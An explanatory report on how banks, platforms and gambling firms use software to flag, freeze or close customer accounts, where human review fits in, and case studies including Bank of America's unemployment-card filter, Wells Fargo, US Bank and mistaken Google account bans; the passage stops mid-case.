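# Human review of automated account restrictions and closures

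## How does software come to restrict or close an account?

Banks, online platforms and gambling operators use software to monitor customer accounts and restrict or close those that show signs of crime, rule-breaking or harm. A restriction is any limit on an account, from a hold on one payment to a freeze, which stops the customer from using any part of the account or the money or data in it. Some restrictions are interim, lasting only until someone makes a final decision. A closure permanently ends the account or the firm's whole relationship with the customer. In human review, a person examines the case and can confirm, change or lift the restriction.

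Retail and wholesale banks in the UK ended 45,091 customer relationships for financial crime reasons in 2016/17 and 453,230 in 2024/25, according to *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator. In Australia, a law that took effect on 10 December 2025 bars children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. Companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of that month, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, an announcement by the online safety regulator, eSafety. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported a total of more than 750,000 for its own platforms by the end of June 2026. None of these counts shows how many accounts software closed without a person looking at them first.

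### One customer's case

Helen Marsh, an invented customer of an app-based UK bank, repairs furniture and seldom has more than £2,000 in her account. One Friday evening she sells her late father's van for £6,500 to a man who has never paid her before. Ten minutes after the money arrives, she tries to send half of it to her brother, whom she has never paid from this account.

Each of these facts is a signal, a feature of the account or its use that software can compare with known patterns. Criminals often move stolen money through other people's accounts, so a large sum that arrives from a stranger and leaves at once is a warning sign. However, the same pattern appears when two heirs sell a van and split the money.

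The software can use a rule or a score to turn signals into a flag. A rule is a fixed condition that staff write, such as flagging any account that receives more than three times its usual balance and sends out a third of that within an hour. A score is a single number that a statistical model trained on past cases calculates from many signals. The bank chooses a threshold, and the software flags accounts that score above it.

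In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) trained a model to score applications to open a bank account for fraud, using a synthetic dataset of one million applications generated from real, anonymised ones. They set the threshold for flagging an application so that the model would flag 5% of honest applicants. The resulting threshold was 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model caught 57.9% of the fraudulent applications. If the score is read as a probability, an applicant just above the threshold had about a one in twenty chance of being a fraudster. An applicant can therefore be flagged even when the score implies that fraud is unlikely.

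According to Alves and colleagues, it is common for the highest-scoring cases to go to human reviewers and the rest to pass automatically. A bank can also let the software act first. In *Our response to the BBC Watchdog report* (2019), the app-based bank Monzo says that its automated rules flag activity and sometimes block the account, and that it aims to have a person look at it within ten minutes, day or night. Helen Marsh's bank works this way. Her score passes the threshold and the software freezes her account. The reviewer who opens the file that evening sees a large payment with no explanation and leaves the freeze in place.

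She receives a notice in the app requesting the source of the money, with no reason given. *Why we restrict or close Monzo accounts* (Monzo, 2019) gives two reasons for withholding an explanation: details could help criminals get around the checks, and the law limits what a bank may disclose when disclosure could affect an investigation (the offence of "tipping off").

If bank staff suspect crime, they report it internally to a nominated officer, who decides whether to pass the report to the National Crime Agency. According to FCA figures for banks and building societies, nominated officers received 1,684,712 internal reports in 2024/25, and the firms sent 620,872 to the agency, or about 37%. The same firms employed the equivalent of about 20,000 full-time staff in financial crime roles, so human judgement is already a large part of the process, though customers seldom see it.

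Helen Marsh can appeal a bank's decision by making a complaint. The bank has 15 days to answer a complaint about a freeze, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Frozen accounts and blocked payments*. After that, she can go to the ombudsman, a free alternative to the courts. The ombudsman considers the bank's reasons and evidence, how it told her about the restriction, and whether the restriction was proportionate to her circumstances. The bank has eight weeks to answer a complaint about a closure, according to the Service's *Bank account closures*, and remedies can include reopening the account.

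She sends the sale receipt and a photograph of the van's papers on Saturday. On Tuesday a reviewer accepts them and lifts the freeze.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service decision *DRN-4525574*, Monzo blocked a customer's accounts for two days in August 2023. The app referred to an £18 payment, while staff asked about a £55.62 customs refund from the tax authority. Monzo accepted that it had not carried out its review correctly and paid £75.01 in compensation plus interest. In another decision, *DRN-5119285*, Monzo blocked a man's account for six days, unblocked it, and then closed it after a further review by a specialist team.

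A third customer, Mr U in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5776674*, went through almost every stage in 2025. Monzo blocked his account in May and asked for his source of funds. In June it gave him two months' notice of closure and told him he could use the account again, but then closed it immediately. He had repeatedly told the bank that he needed his balance of just over £70. Monzo offered him £100 for its poor service. The ombudsman agreed that the service was poor but rejected the complaint, relying on evidence from the bank that Mr U was not allowed to see. The published decision leaves out what prompted the review, so readers cannot tell whether software or a member of staff first picked out the account.

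### From a held payment to a closed account

| Action | What the customer loses | How far the firm can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on one payment | One transfer or deposit, for hours or days | Fully, unless the payment had a deadline |
| Limit on some functions | Bank transfers, posting in groups, or deposits above a cap | Fully, apart from the time lost |
| Freeze | All use of the account | In minutes, but missed bills and their consequences remain |
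| Closure with notice | The account, after time to move elsewhere | By reopening the account |
| Immediate closure | The account at once, and often the money for some weeks | By reopening, though contacts, income or credit standing may have gone |

A restriction can do lasting damage even if it is easy to lift. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) focused much of its work on refusals and closures because a suspension is revocable and its harm "can therefore be limited", but it accepted that suspensions can cause significant harm. This matters most for customers with little money in reserve, who may miss a rent payment before their account is reinstated. Partial restrictions avoid some of this harm. Monzo, for example, may let a customer go on receiving wages or benefits and spend a limited amount by card while a review continues.

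Customers often lose access to both their account and their money when a closure begins. In 2019 Monzo took an average of 2.7 weeks to return funds after closing an account over suspected financial crime. Monzo now gives 90 days' notice in most cases. Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* reports that the new UK notice rules apply to contracts agreed from 28 April 2026. The rules still make an exception for suspected fraud.

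Platforms use a longer series of penalties. Meta's *Restricting accounts* sets out a system of strikes for Facebook, in which a first violation usually brings a warning, the next few bring limits on particular features, and the seventh brings a one-day ban on posting. The bans then lengthen to three, seven and 30 days. Meta's *Disabling accounts* gives different numbers, under which five strikes can lead to a 30-day ban or removal, and the gravest violations lead to immediate removal. Instagram does not have the graduated suspensions. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) criticised the lack of any step between letting strikes accumulate and removing an account permanently. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, and this was its first ruling on a permanently disabled account.

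### Whom the action protects

Freezing a hijacked account protects the account holder, because someone else may be spending the money. When the firm suspects the account holder of fraud, it freezes the account to protect other people and itself. Customers have the same interest in a quick answer in both cases, but one whose account was hijacked has good reason to cooperate and can usually resolve the problem by proving their identity.

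Controls on money laundering protect the public, the victims of the crime that produced the money, and the bank's legal position, but they do not protect the customer under suspicion, who may not learn what the suspicion is.

Platforms enforce their rules mainly for the sake of other users. The Oversight Board, for example, agreed that Meta was right to disable an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face.

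Some restrictions protect customers from harm they may not recognise. Under the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), British gambling operators must watch for signs such as rising deposits, overnight play and attempts to win back losses. Their responses range from pop-up messages and phone calls to spending limits, enforced breaks and ending the business relationship. An unnecessary block stops someone from gambling lawfully, but a delay can let a customer lose more money that night.

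Scam victims are also hard to protect, since they often believe the scammer and want the payment to go through. Singapore's police can order banks to stop a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit for 30 days, and can extend the order up to five times, to about six months in all. The person can still apply for money for daily expenses and bills, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). Age limits, too, are meant to protect the user. Australia's social media rule aims to shield children from pressures and risks that come with being logged in, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*.

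One signal can fit several of these grounds. Helen Marsh's transfer could be a criminal passing on stolen money, a hijacker emptying her account, or a victim paying a scammer who poses as her brother. The freeze is the same in each case, but it is most useful to ask where the money came from in the first, who is holding the phone in the second, and who told her to make the payment in the third. A bank's purpose may also change. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5898136*, Monzo blocked a payment and suspended an account to protect the customer from a suspected scam, which the ombudsman considered fair. Monzo also closed the account, and the customer complained that he could not find out why.

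### When the flag is wrong

A false positive is an honest or unharmed customer whom the system wrongly flags, such as Helen Marsh. A false negative is a case of misuse or harm that the system misses. The two threats against the journalist were false negatives until she complained to people she knew at Meta.

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that were flagged correctly. If a bank flags 100 accounts and 30 of them involve fraud, its precision is 30%. The 5% in the experiment by Alves and colleagues is a different measure, the share of honest applicants whom the model flags. Because honest customers far outnumber fraudsters, a system can flag only a small share of honest customers and still have low precision.

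Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The figures cover posts and other content and do not measure the accuracy of account closures. They also exclude violations the company missed, so a platform that removed only the most blatant violations would have high precision even though it missed many others.

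Banks find it harder to measure their errors because they may never learn the truth about a flagged account. In the case of the six-day block, the ombudsman found that the customer's documents did not clearly show that the payment came from a legitimate source. That finding supports the bank's decision but does not show that the money was criminal. Poor records also make errors harder to measure. When the FCA asked firms why they had refused or closed accounts, several had to correct their stated reasons after checking the files by hand, and many had put large numbers of cases under "other".

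### Where a person can stand

In prior review, a person examines the case before the restriction takes effect. In Singapore, a police officer assesses the facts before issuing a scam order, and may issue one only as a last resort, after other attempts to persuade the victim. Butler (2026), in *De-banking in the US*, argues that after any alert, a bank should investigate before deciding to end the relationship, give the customer a chance to respond, and make a written finding that lesser measures would not be enough.

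A person can also review a case after software has imposed an interim restriction, as in Monzo's ten-minute check, and decide whether the restriction should continue. On appeal, a person reviews only the cases that customers challenge. Many users who wrote to the Oversight Board believed that software had both disabled their accounts and rejected their appeals. Their comments show only how the process appears to users, who cannot see whether a person or software handled an appeal.

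In an audit, people check a sample of past decisions to find out how often the system is wrong. Meta's *Precision* describes reviewers who label samples of removed content as violating or not, sometimes in pairs, with a third person to settle disagreements. An audit can lead a firm to change a rule or a threshold, but it happens after the customers in the sample have already been restricted.

Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute's *Humans in the loop* defines "human in the loop" as a process or design that integrates human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making. A bank could meet that definition with a person in any of the four positions, but the results for Helen Marsh would have differed greatly. With prior review, she might never have lost access to her money. The check after the freeze could have ended it within minutes if the reviewer had known about the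 van. If the bank had offered review only on appeal, the freeze would have lasted until she complained and someone answered. An audit might have found the mistake months later, which would have helped other customers.

Even a regulator's guidance can be unclear about human review. In its revised *Customer interaction guidance* (2023), the Gambling Commission tells operators that use automated processes to "manually review their operation in each individual customer's case". Below that rule, it explains that a substantive manual review is unnecessary unless the customer contests the decision. An operator could reasonably wonder whether staff must look at every block, and how closely.

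Online platforms in the EU must report their moderation decisions to a public database. The European Commission counted 43% of some 3.8 billion decisions over six months, most of them about content, as fully automated. A person took some part in the rest, but the percentage does not show at what point. The database does record detection and decision separately, according to the Commission's *API and Schema*, so a platform can report that software found a case and a person decided it.

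ICO's *What is ADM?*, draft guidance from the UK data protection regulator, tells firms to determine whether a decision is legally solely automated by identifying the actual decision and asking whether a person was meaningfully involved at the right point. An account case may contain more than one decision. If software freezes an account on Friday and a member of staff closes it on Tuesday, a person made the closure decision, but no person decided on the freeze, which had already lasted four days.

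## What went wrong when accounts were frozen by mistake?

Bank of America froze the accounts of tens of thousands of unemployed people in 2020 and 2021 because an automated filter had flagged them. It did not investigate further before freezing them. The bank was paying benefits for 12 US states on prepaid debit cards, each linked to an account. In July 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, penalised the bank. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) describes the events in detail, although the bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

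### An automated filter at Bank of America

US unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, and the rush of benefit claims brought a lot of fraud. According to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, identity thieves targeted people entitled to benefits, while other criminals obtained benefits themselves and then falsely reported account errors to get more money. The bank had to work out which reports of lost money were genuine.

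A customer can send the bank a notice of error about a payment they did not make. Under US law, the bank must then investigate in good faith and have a reasonable basis for concluding that there was no error. Until late September 2020, Bank of America's investigations could include comparing the transaction's location with the customer's home and usual spending, checking cash machine camera footage, and contacting the customer.

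The number of notices rose sharply over the summer. On 28 September the bank introduced a filter with three indicators, which the CFPB does not name in the order. If a notice matched any of them, the bank skipped its earlier steps, concluded automatically that no error had occurred and froze the account. It also refused new benefit payments into frozen accounts. A customer who reported a theft could therefore lose the stolen money, access to the rest of the balance and the next payment.

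For about two months that autumn, the freezes did not take effect as the bank had intended. When the bank discovered the problem, it froze the flagged accounts on about 17 December, except those where the customer had asked it to reconsider or it had already reversed its decision. By then some of the flags were more than two months old.

The CFPB found that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would sometimes be wrong. The bank acknowledged in an internal presentation from September 2020 that finding fraud would "require a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable".

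Between 28 September 2020 and 8 June 2021, the bank used the filter alone to reject about 188,000 notices, or about 5,200 a week, from customers whom the CFPB counts as wrongly refused. If each review had taken an hour, roughly 150 full-time staff could have handled them. The real workload would have been heavier, because staff would also have had to review the fraudulent claims that the filter rejected correctly. The CFPB gives no figure for those, so neither the full workload nor the filter's precision can be calculated.

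The bank's ability to manage reviews depended partly on how many people it employed. Through September 2020, fewer than 300 agents nationwide staffed the only division that could take these notices by phone, and callers waited more than an hour on average from September to December. The bank could have hired more people, but finding and training investigators during a pandemic would have taken time.

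The bank also ran the filter on old California claims that it had already investigated and paid, and reversed more than 11,000 refunds as a result. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only if the customer asked it to reconsider.

Many customers in California could not easily find out what had happened to their accounts. The bank's refusal letters mentioned suspicious activity but left out the freeze. From December 2020, the bank sent a separate letter about the freeze several days after the freeze began, but it never told some customers.

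To regain access, customers generally had to prove their identity again to the state's Employment Development Department, which had approved their benefits, rather than to the bank. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week. In August it answered and resolved 1% of its calls. Bank staff met with the department dozens of times that summer but did not mention the filter before switching it on.

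Customers went weeks, and sometimes months, without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility bills or paid late fees and interest on other accounts, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car. On 18 March 2021 the bank began letting customers lift the restriction by proving their identity directly to the bank. It still used the same filter to reject claims, but customers could now undo the restriction more quickly.

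In June 2021, a US court barred Bank of America from considering the filter's results when it investigated or resolved claims from customers in California (*Yick v. Bank of America*). That month, the bank stopped relying solely on the filter anywhere in the country.

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The CFPB also ordered the bank to pay the refunds it had wrongly denied, plus a lump sum for the harm caused by the restriction. Customers with larger losses could submit evidence and ask for more. The CFPB estimated the total redress at hundreds of millions of dollars.

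The order bars the bank from rejecting a notice of error, or freezing an unemployment benefit account, solely on the result of an automated fraud filter. When the bank investigates a notice, it must consider all relevant information, including its own records. The CFPB set no similar minimum for a freeze, so the order does not specify how closely someone must look at an account before the bank freezes it, or whether a second piece of automated evidence would be enough.

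### Employee review at Wells Fargo

Although Wells Fargo's process included employees, its freezes affected more than one million customers. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (December 2022) against the bank, an automated system picked out accounts with suspect deposits "for employee review". From at least 2011 to October 2016, the bank typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts when it believed a deposit was fraudulent. Customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the money.

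The CFPB does not describe what the employees looked at, how long they took or how often they cleared a customer. They may have examined each account carefully, or may have followed the system's flag out of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated output despite evidence against it. The CFPB objected to the size of the restriction. A suspect deposit gave the bank a reason to hold that deposit, but the freeze also blocked access to unrelated money.

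The one million figure is therefore not a count of false positives. Some of the deposits were probably fraudulent, and some of the people who made them may have been victims themselves, such as a seller who had accepted a forged cheque. That seller's wages, held in the same account, would still have been legitimate.

The CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to place a hold on the individual deposit, or use another restriction short of a full freeze, whenever that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank, which had begun using narrower restrictions before the order, could still freeze a whole account when the circumstances justified it. It also agreed to pay over $160 million to the affected customers, with a minimum of $150 each. The order's $1.7 billion penalty also covered car loans, mortgages and fees, so it is little guide to how serious the CFPB considered the freezes.

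Helen Marsh's bank could have held only the payment for the van and left her the money she already had, so she could buy food and pay bills over the weekend. A reviewer on Friday evening could not have known whether the buyer's payment was honest, but could have seen from Marsh's statement that the rest of her money was there before it arrived.

The two orders deal with different faults. Wells Fargo's practice might well have satisfied the Bank of America order's ban on freezes based on a filter alone, because Wells Fargo's system sent accounts to employees. Bank of America could have replaced its freezes with smaller holds and still refused thousands of honest claims. Human review can correct a mistaken suspicion, but if reviewers can choose only between a full freeze and no action, even careful ones will sometimes restrict far more than the evidence justifies.

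### Getting back into a US Bank account

US Bank also paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards, for at least 19 states and the District of Columbia. In the summer of 2020 it adopted new criteria for freezing accounts over suspected fraud and froze the accounts of tens of thousands of people entitled to their benefits. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) against the bank does not specify whether software or staff applied the criteria. Its main finding on the freezes was that customers had no adequate way to get them lifted.

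At first, the bank told customers to send identity documents by fax or through its website. In August 2020 it instructed its call centre to ask for three documents, including a tax record. Staff were slow to review them and rejected some as blurry, and customers often had to fax them again. In September the bank added a phone tool that accepted a photograph of the customer and their identity document, but half of those submissions failed, according to its data from 7 December 2020. Until January 2021 the bank also kept freezing the accounts of people who had already proved who they were.

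Customers whose accounts US Bank froze between August and November 2020 waited a month or longer, on average, to regain access. The people checking the documents contributed to the delay, so human involvement alone did not ensure that errors were corrected quickly. The CFPB required the bank to have adequate processes for handling identity documents promptly before making account access depend on them. Banking Dive reported that US Bank defended the freezes as an anti-fraud measure after a 40-fold increase in the state benefits it had to distribute.

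### Whether the orders still stand

Wells Fargo (2025) announced in January 2025 that its order had ended. Under its terms, the order could end 180 days after the bank confirmed that it had met every requirement, or after three years at the latest.

The CFPB ended the US Bank order on 22 September 2025, years ahead of schedule, and waived any alleged failure to comply with it. By then the bank had paid the CFPB's $15 million penalty and made the redress payments, which the CFPB's *U.S. Bank National Association* puts at $5.7 million. The OCC separately fined the bank $15 million. According to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* (2025), this was one of a series of cases that the CFPB closed early as it prepared for staff cuts.

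In June 2026 the OCC terminated its order against Bank of America, as Hill (2026) reported in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*. The CFPB's order, which contains the ban on filter-only freezes, runs until at least July 2027 unless the CFPB ends it sooner. In late June 2026, the CFPB's page on the case, *Bank of America, N.A*, showed no termination.

When a regulator's order ends, the bank no longer has the special duties it imposed but must still obey the law that the regulator enforced. Customers can also sue. In June 2026, six years after the first freezes, Bank of America was still fighting a group of lawsuits over the California benefit cards and asked the court to stop treating the customers as classes. It argued that new evidence of benefits fraud made a class trial impossible (Perera, 2026, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*). The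 parties also disagreed about how to separate honest customers from fraudsters.

### A mistaken suspension at Google

Google made a similar mistake with a single account in November 2026, according to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026). It disabled the account of a developer known as Noah while he was verifying his identity to use Antigravity, the company's AI coding tool. He posted a screenshot on 28 November, millions of people saw it, and Google restored the account within a day.

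*Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the suspension notice suggested a bot might have created the account and that someone had used it with other accounts to break Google's rules. Noah said he had triggered Google's fraud detection by starting a trial after leaving the account unused for a long time. It was a secondary account, so he had not lost his main email. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said that its automated checks for hijacking and abuse produce false positives in rare cases.

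Many developers had assumed that Google was punishing Noah for how he used its AI tools. Google denied this and rewrote Antigravity's terms. According to *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026), a user who breaks the terms can now lose access to that tool but not to the rest of the Google account, and can appeal. The new terms would not have helped Noah, whose suspension came from fraud checks on the account as a whole. Google also said it was expanding verification by text message so that more people could restore suspended accounts themselves, which might have helped him.

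That same weekend another developer, Ed Andersen, complained that Google had frozen his whole payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his Android phone. The freeze stopped his account with AdSense, Google's advertising service, and that in turn suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. He did not report losing his entire Google account, though Elon Musk repeated the story as if customers had. Andersen wanted Google to block only the service where a problem arose. The CFPB had ordered something similar at Wells Fargo, which could no longer freeze a whole account over a suspect deposit if a narrower restriction would do.

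Heavy publicity may have helped Noah get his problem fixed quickly. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publicly promised that the company would fix it. Sharma points out that most people in Noah's position have only the appeal form. This one case doesn't show how long the form alone would have taken.

Until 18 March 2021, Bank of America let Californian customers avoid proving their identity through the overwhelmed state agency only if they made a complaint of particular hardship that reached the bank's executives. The CFPB found that the complaint had to come through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. This suggests that the bank could restore an account without the agency if someone senior took an interest.

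Such exceptions help the people who receive them, but they are a poor way to choose whose case gets attention. A customer with a lawyer or a large following may have no stronger evidence or greater need than one who has spent the week calling support. The exceptions also make errors look rarer and easier to fix than they are, because the public mostly hears about cases that someone has already fixed.

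### The bankers' claim about human review

In January 2024, a month after the US Bank order, the American Bankers Association (ABA), a trade body, responded to newspaper stories about customers whose banks had closed their accounts with little explanation. In *Closing the book on account closures*, Trew (2024), the ABA's senior counsel on money laundering rules, wrote that no decision to close an account is made "by an algorithm without human review". Trew described a process in which a bank detects unusual activity, investigates it, typically asks the customer questions, and considers closing the account only if it is still concerned.

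The Bank of America case concerned freezes, and the CFPB did not find that the bank had closed accounts by software alone, so the case does not disprove this claim. It does show that a major bank, faced with more work than it thought its staff could manage, let a filter cut customers off from their money without further investigation. An assurance that covers only closures therefore leaves out some of the most harmful automated decisions on record.

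A long freeze can be worse than a closure for a customer who depends on the account. When Wells Fargo closed an account, it returned the money. Customers with frozen Bank of America accounts could not withdraw their money for weeks or months, and the accounts could not receive the next benefit payment.

Wells Fargo's practice is closer to what Trew describes, since its system flagged accounts for employees and the bank later closed them. But customers went without their money for at least two weeks on average before the closure. Even if the ABA's claim is true of every one of those closures, it doesn't show whether the earlier freezes were reasonable.

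Trew gives no figures on how many closures staff examine or how often they reject the software's flag. Customers can seldom find out either, because US law also bans tipping them off. Trew acknowledges that some warning signs are vague and also catch innocent behaviour, and suggests that honest customers explain unusual transactions to the bank in advance. That advice makes sense only if the bank's data can lack the facts that would clear the customer.

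## What does a machine lack context for?

Software that monitors a bank account works from what the bank has recorded, such as payments, balances, logins and the customer's stated job. It can calculate that a deposit is fifty times larger than usual, but those records may not show that the customer has just sold a house. They may also not show why a customer did something or who influences the customer. The software may not consider what the customer would lose if the account were restricted or closed, and the bank may not have anticipated the customer's situation when it wrote the rule.

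Each of the five gaps has caused customers to lose the use of their accounts. Firms seldom disclose whether software or an employee first flagged an account, so the software's role in these cases is often uncertain.

### Facts missing from the record

Mr and Mrs R sold their house in May 2020 and rented while they waited to buy another. On 14 October, the day before they were due to complete the purchase, HSBC blocked their account. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3324211*, Mrs R says that the couple had also sold furniture and belongings, deposited the proceeds in cash, and given branch staff the papers for those sales. Large cash deposits are a common warning sign of money laundering, though the decision does not give HSBC's reason for reviewing the account.

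The sale papers would have shown where the money came from. HSBC had contacted Mrs R two weeks before the block, but she did not want to discuss the account by phone, and her husband's hospital appointments kept her from going to the branch. The bank lifted the block after eight days, and the couple still bought the house. The ombudsman found the review fair but awarded £50 for how staff had treated her.

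A record can also be wrong. Atilio Andrade, an Ecuadorian who ran a small money-transfer business in Valencia, Spain, moved to a new bank after his old one blocked his accounts without explanation. The new bank froze his accounts almost immediately. After months of asking, he learned that it had labelled his transfers as currency exchange, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?*, an investigation by a European group that studies automated decisions. Banks treat currency exchange as high risk, so the label may have set off the automated screening repeatedly. Someone who compared the label with what the business did could have corrected it, but Andrade fought for two years.

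Koffi Agodjro, an imam in France, was working as a chaplain at the 2024 Paris Olympics when he discovered that a bank had closed his mosque's account. The bank gave no reason, so nobody outside it can tell whether the decision missed a relevant fact. AlgorithmWatch could not confirm that an algorithm caused the closure in either man's case. Andrade's first bank denied using AI to close accounts. When the investigators presented compliance documents that described automated detection, the bank said that it did use algorithms but that a person always made the final decision.

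Banks also receive suspicions from other firms without the facts behind them. In the UK, members of the fraud prevention service Cifas file markers against people they suspect, and other members check the database when considering applications or reviewing accounts. McKeon (2023) reported in *Innocent people losing bank accounts thanks to AI, lawyer warns* that members filed about 409,000 markers in 2022, up from 305,000 in 2017. The lawyer, Jeremy Asher, said that most markers are correct but that firms with automated processes often "just won't look behind it". Cifas replied that the evidence for a marker must meet its standard of proof, and that a marker should trigger an investigation. Asher specialises in overturning markers, so he mostly sees cases that went wrong. Both could be right if the evidence exists but the bank acting on the marker never asks for it.

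### The purpose of a photograph or a post

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the press calls Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment with a doctor. His phone backed up the photographs to Google, and two days later Google disabled his account, according to The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022). He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. Google also ran his phone plan, so he lost his phone number and could not receive the security codes for his other accounts.

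Google's software had correctly detected explicit images of a child's genitals. The company built the tool in 2018 to find abuse images that no database yet contained, so the tool had to classify each image by its content. The nurse's request and the appointment would have shown why Mark took the photographs, but the images contained no record of either.

Under Google's usual process, an employee would have looked at the photographs before the company locked Mark's account and reported him. Mark explained the infection on the appeal form, but Google rejected the appeal within days without giving a reason. The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google their report, but the company refused again.

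The same thing happened a day later to a father in Houston, whom the newspaper calls Cassio. A detective quickly cleared him after reading his messages with the paediatrician. Google could have asked both men for the same evidence. It would have needed more than their word, since an abuser might offer the same excuse, but a doctor's office can confirm an appointment.

Google instead judged the purpose from the images. Claire Lilley, its head of child safety operations, said that the company had consulted paediatricians so that reviewers would recognise medical conditions, and that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs. A parent may notice a swelling that a stranger cannot make out on a screen. Lilley added that a wider search of the account had found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it probably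 showed a family moment one morning. Google stood by both closures. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that neither father recovered his account, though one got back some of the data that Google had given to the police.

It is hard to know how often the missing context is the user's purpose. EFF, a US digital rights group, cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported to the authorities over child abuse images. In 75% of them, the user had shared the image without malice, for example out of outrage or as a bad joke. Sharing such an image can still harm the child in it, so a platform has good reason to delete it whatever the user meant. The user's purpose matters more when the platform decides whether to close the account or call the police.

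A post that condemns something can look much like a post that promotes it. In September 2026 Sam Illingworth, who writes about AI, posted a TikTok video warning about a trend for sinister pictures of the Cat in the Hat outside homes and schools, some of them with threats. TikTok removed the video and restored it a couple of hours after an appeal, by which time it had lost most of its potential audience. In *Your Own Record Will Not Save You*, Illingworth (2026) argues that the system observed the video accurately and still reached the wrong decision. A customer in that position needs evidence of why they posted the video, because nobody disputes what they posted.

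Such mistakes can also go uncounted in a platform's statistics. TikTok reports a precision of 0.97 for its automated moderation in Europe, but it counts an action as correct unless a user successfully appeals, and users appeal only about one in twenty actions. If Illingworth had not contested the removal, it would have counted as correct.

### The people behind the account

The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman's *Ombudsman Decision* (CIFO, 2025) describes the case of Mrs A, who moved from Jersey to the UK to live with her eldest son. The money from the sale of her house went into her HSBC savings account, and she then wrote cheques for £85,000 and £600,000 to her youngest son. HSBC stopped both cheques in March 2023. After she came to a branch with her youngest son to ask why, the bank began to worry about who controlled her finances, and it blocked her accounts in June.

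A bank's records of two large cheques to a son would look the same whether his mother gave him the money or he stole it. HSBC asked to meet Mrs A with neither son present. It spoke to her by phone in July, but a son was there too, and the private meeting didn't take place until October, at a branch in Jersey with police present. The police ended their investigation in January 2024 and took no action. HSBC released the money in June, after the eldest son had registered a power of attorney, a document that gives one person authority to manage another's affairs.

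Gathering the missing context can hurt the person it is meant to protect. The ombudsman agreed that the bank had been right to protect Mrs A but criticised the delays. HSBC had to pay her £750, on top of £1,029 in legal fees it had already agreed to cover. Her money had earned interest throughout. The ombudsman's adjudicator also noted that after the October meeting Mrs A had wanted to move to a nursing home, where she fell ill.

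Staff raised the concern after a conversation in a branch, so the case is not evidence that software would have missed it, but it does show that a visit can reveal things that a list of payments cannot. A power of attorney is easier for software to handle, because the bank can record it and stop treating a carer's logins as a possible hijack. The document proves that the carer may move the money, but not that each payment is for the customer's benefit. A coercive partner may not need a document if the customer types the password and approves the payment while the partner watches.

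In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4216442*, Santander blocked an account because it feared that a customer sending £40,000 to a man was being scammed. The ombudsman thought the bank had acted exactly as it should. The man represented the account holders in their complaint, but either a trusted friend or someone with power over them might do that, so his role in the complaint did not show which he was.

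### What the customer would lose

Barclays froze a customer's account in November 2025 after he received £5. The customer, Dan, told his story in *Barclays froze my account over £5* (2026), published by Resolver, a service that helps people make complaints. The £5 had been in the account for more than two weeks, and Barclays froze the account shortly after his wages arrived. He could not buy food. The bank told him to visit a branch, but there was none near his home or work, and he had no money for fuel or parking.

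A fraud score doesn't reflect how much a mistake would harm the customer. Two customers can have the same score when one has savings at another bank and the other has nothing until payday. Barclays could probably have seen from its own records that Dan's wages went into the account, but it would have had to ask him whether he had any other money. A small allowance for food and an identity check by video would have prevented most of the harm while the bank investigated. This is Dan's version of events. An investigator at the ombudsman service at first sided with Barclays, so Dan asked for a final decision.

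Timing can matter as much as income. In 2026 the app-based bank Revolut suspended an Oxfordshire woman's account for nearly three weeks in what it called a routine security review. She and her husband could not reach the £37,000 they needed to complete their house purchase, according to Loc (2026), in *Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account*. They had already given notice on their rented home. For a time Revolut also restricted the husband's own account, which left them with no money at all, and their direct debits bounced. The bank would have known how urgent the review was if it had seen a date on a solicitor's letter. After *The Guardian* took up the case, Revolut restored the accounts and offered £175 as a goodwill gesture.

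### When the rule does not fit

Jennifer Watkins, a medical worker in Australia, let her seven-year-old twins use a tablet logged into her Google account. A classmate dared one of them to make a "nudie video", and he uploaded a clip of his bottom to YouTube. Google's software flagged it within minutes, and an employee confirmed the violation. Watkins lost access to her email, documents, photographs and the messages with her work schedule, according to the NZ Herald.

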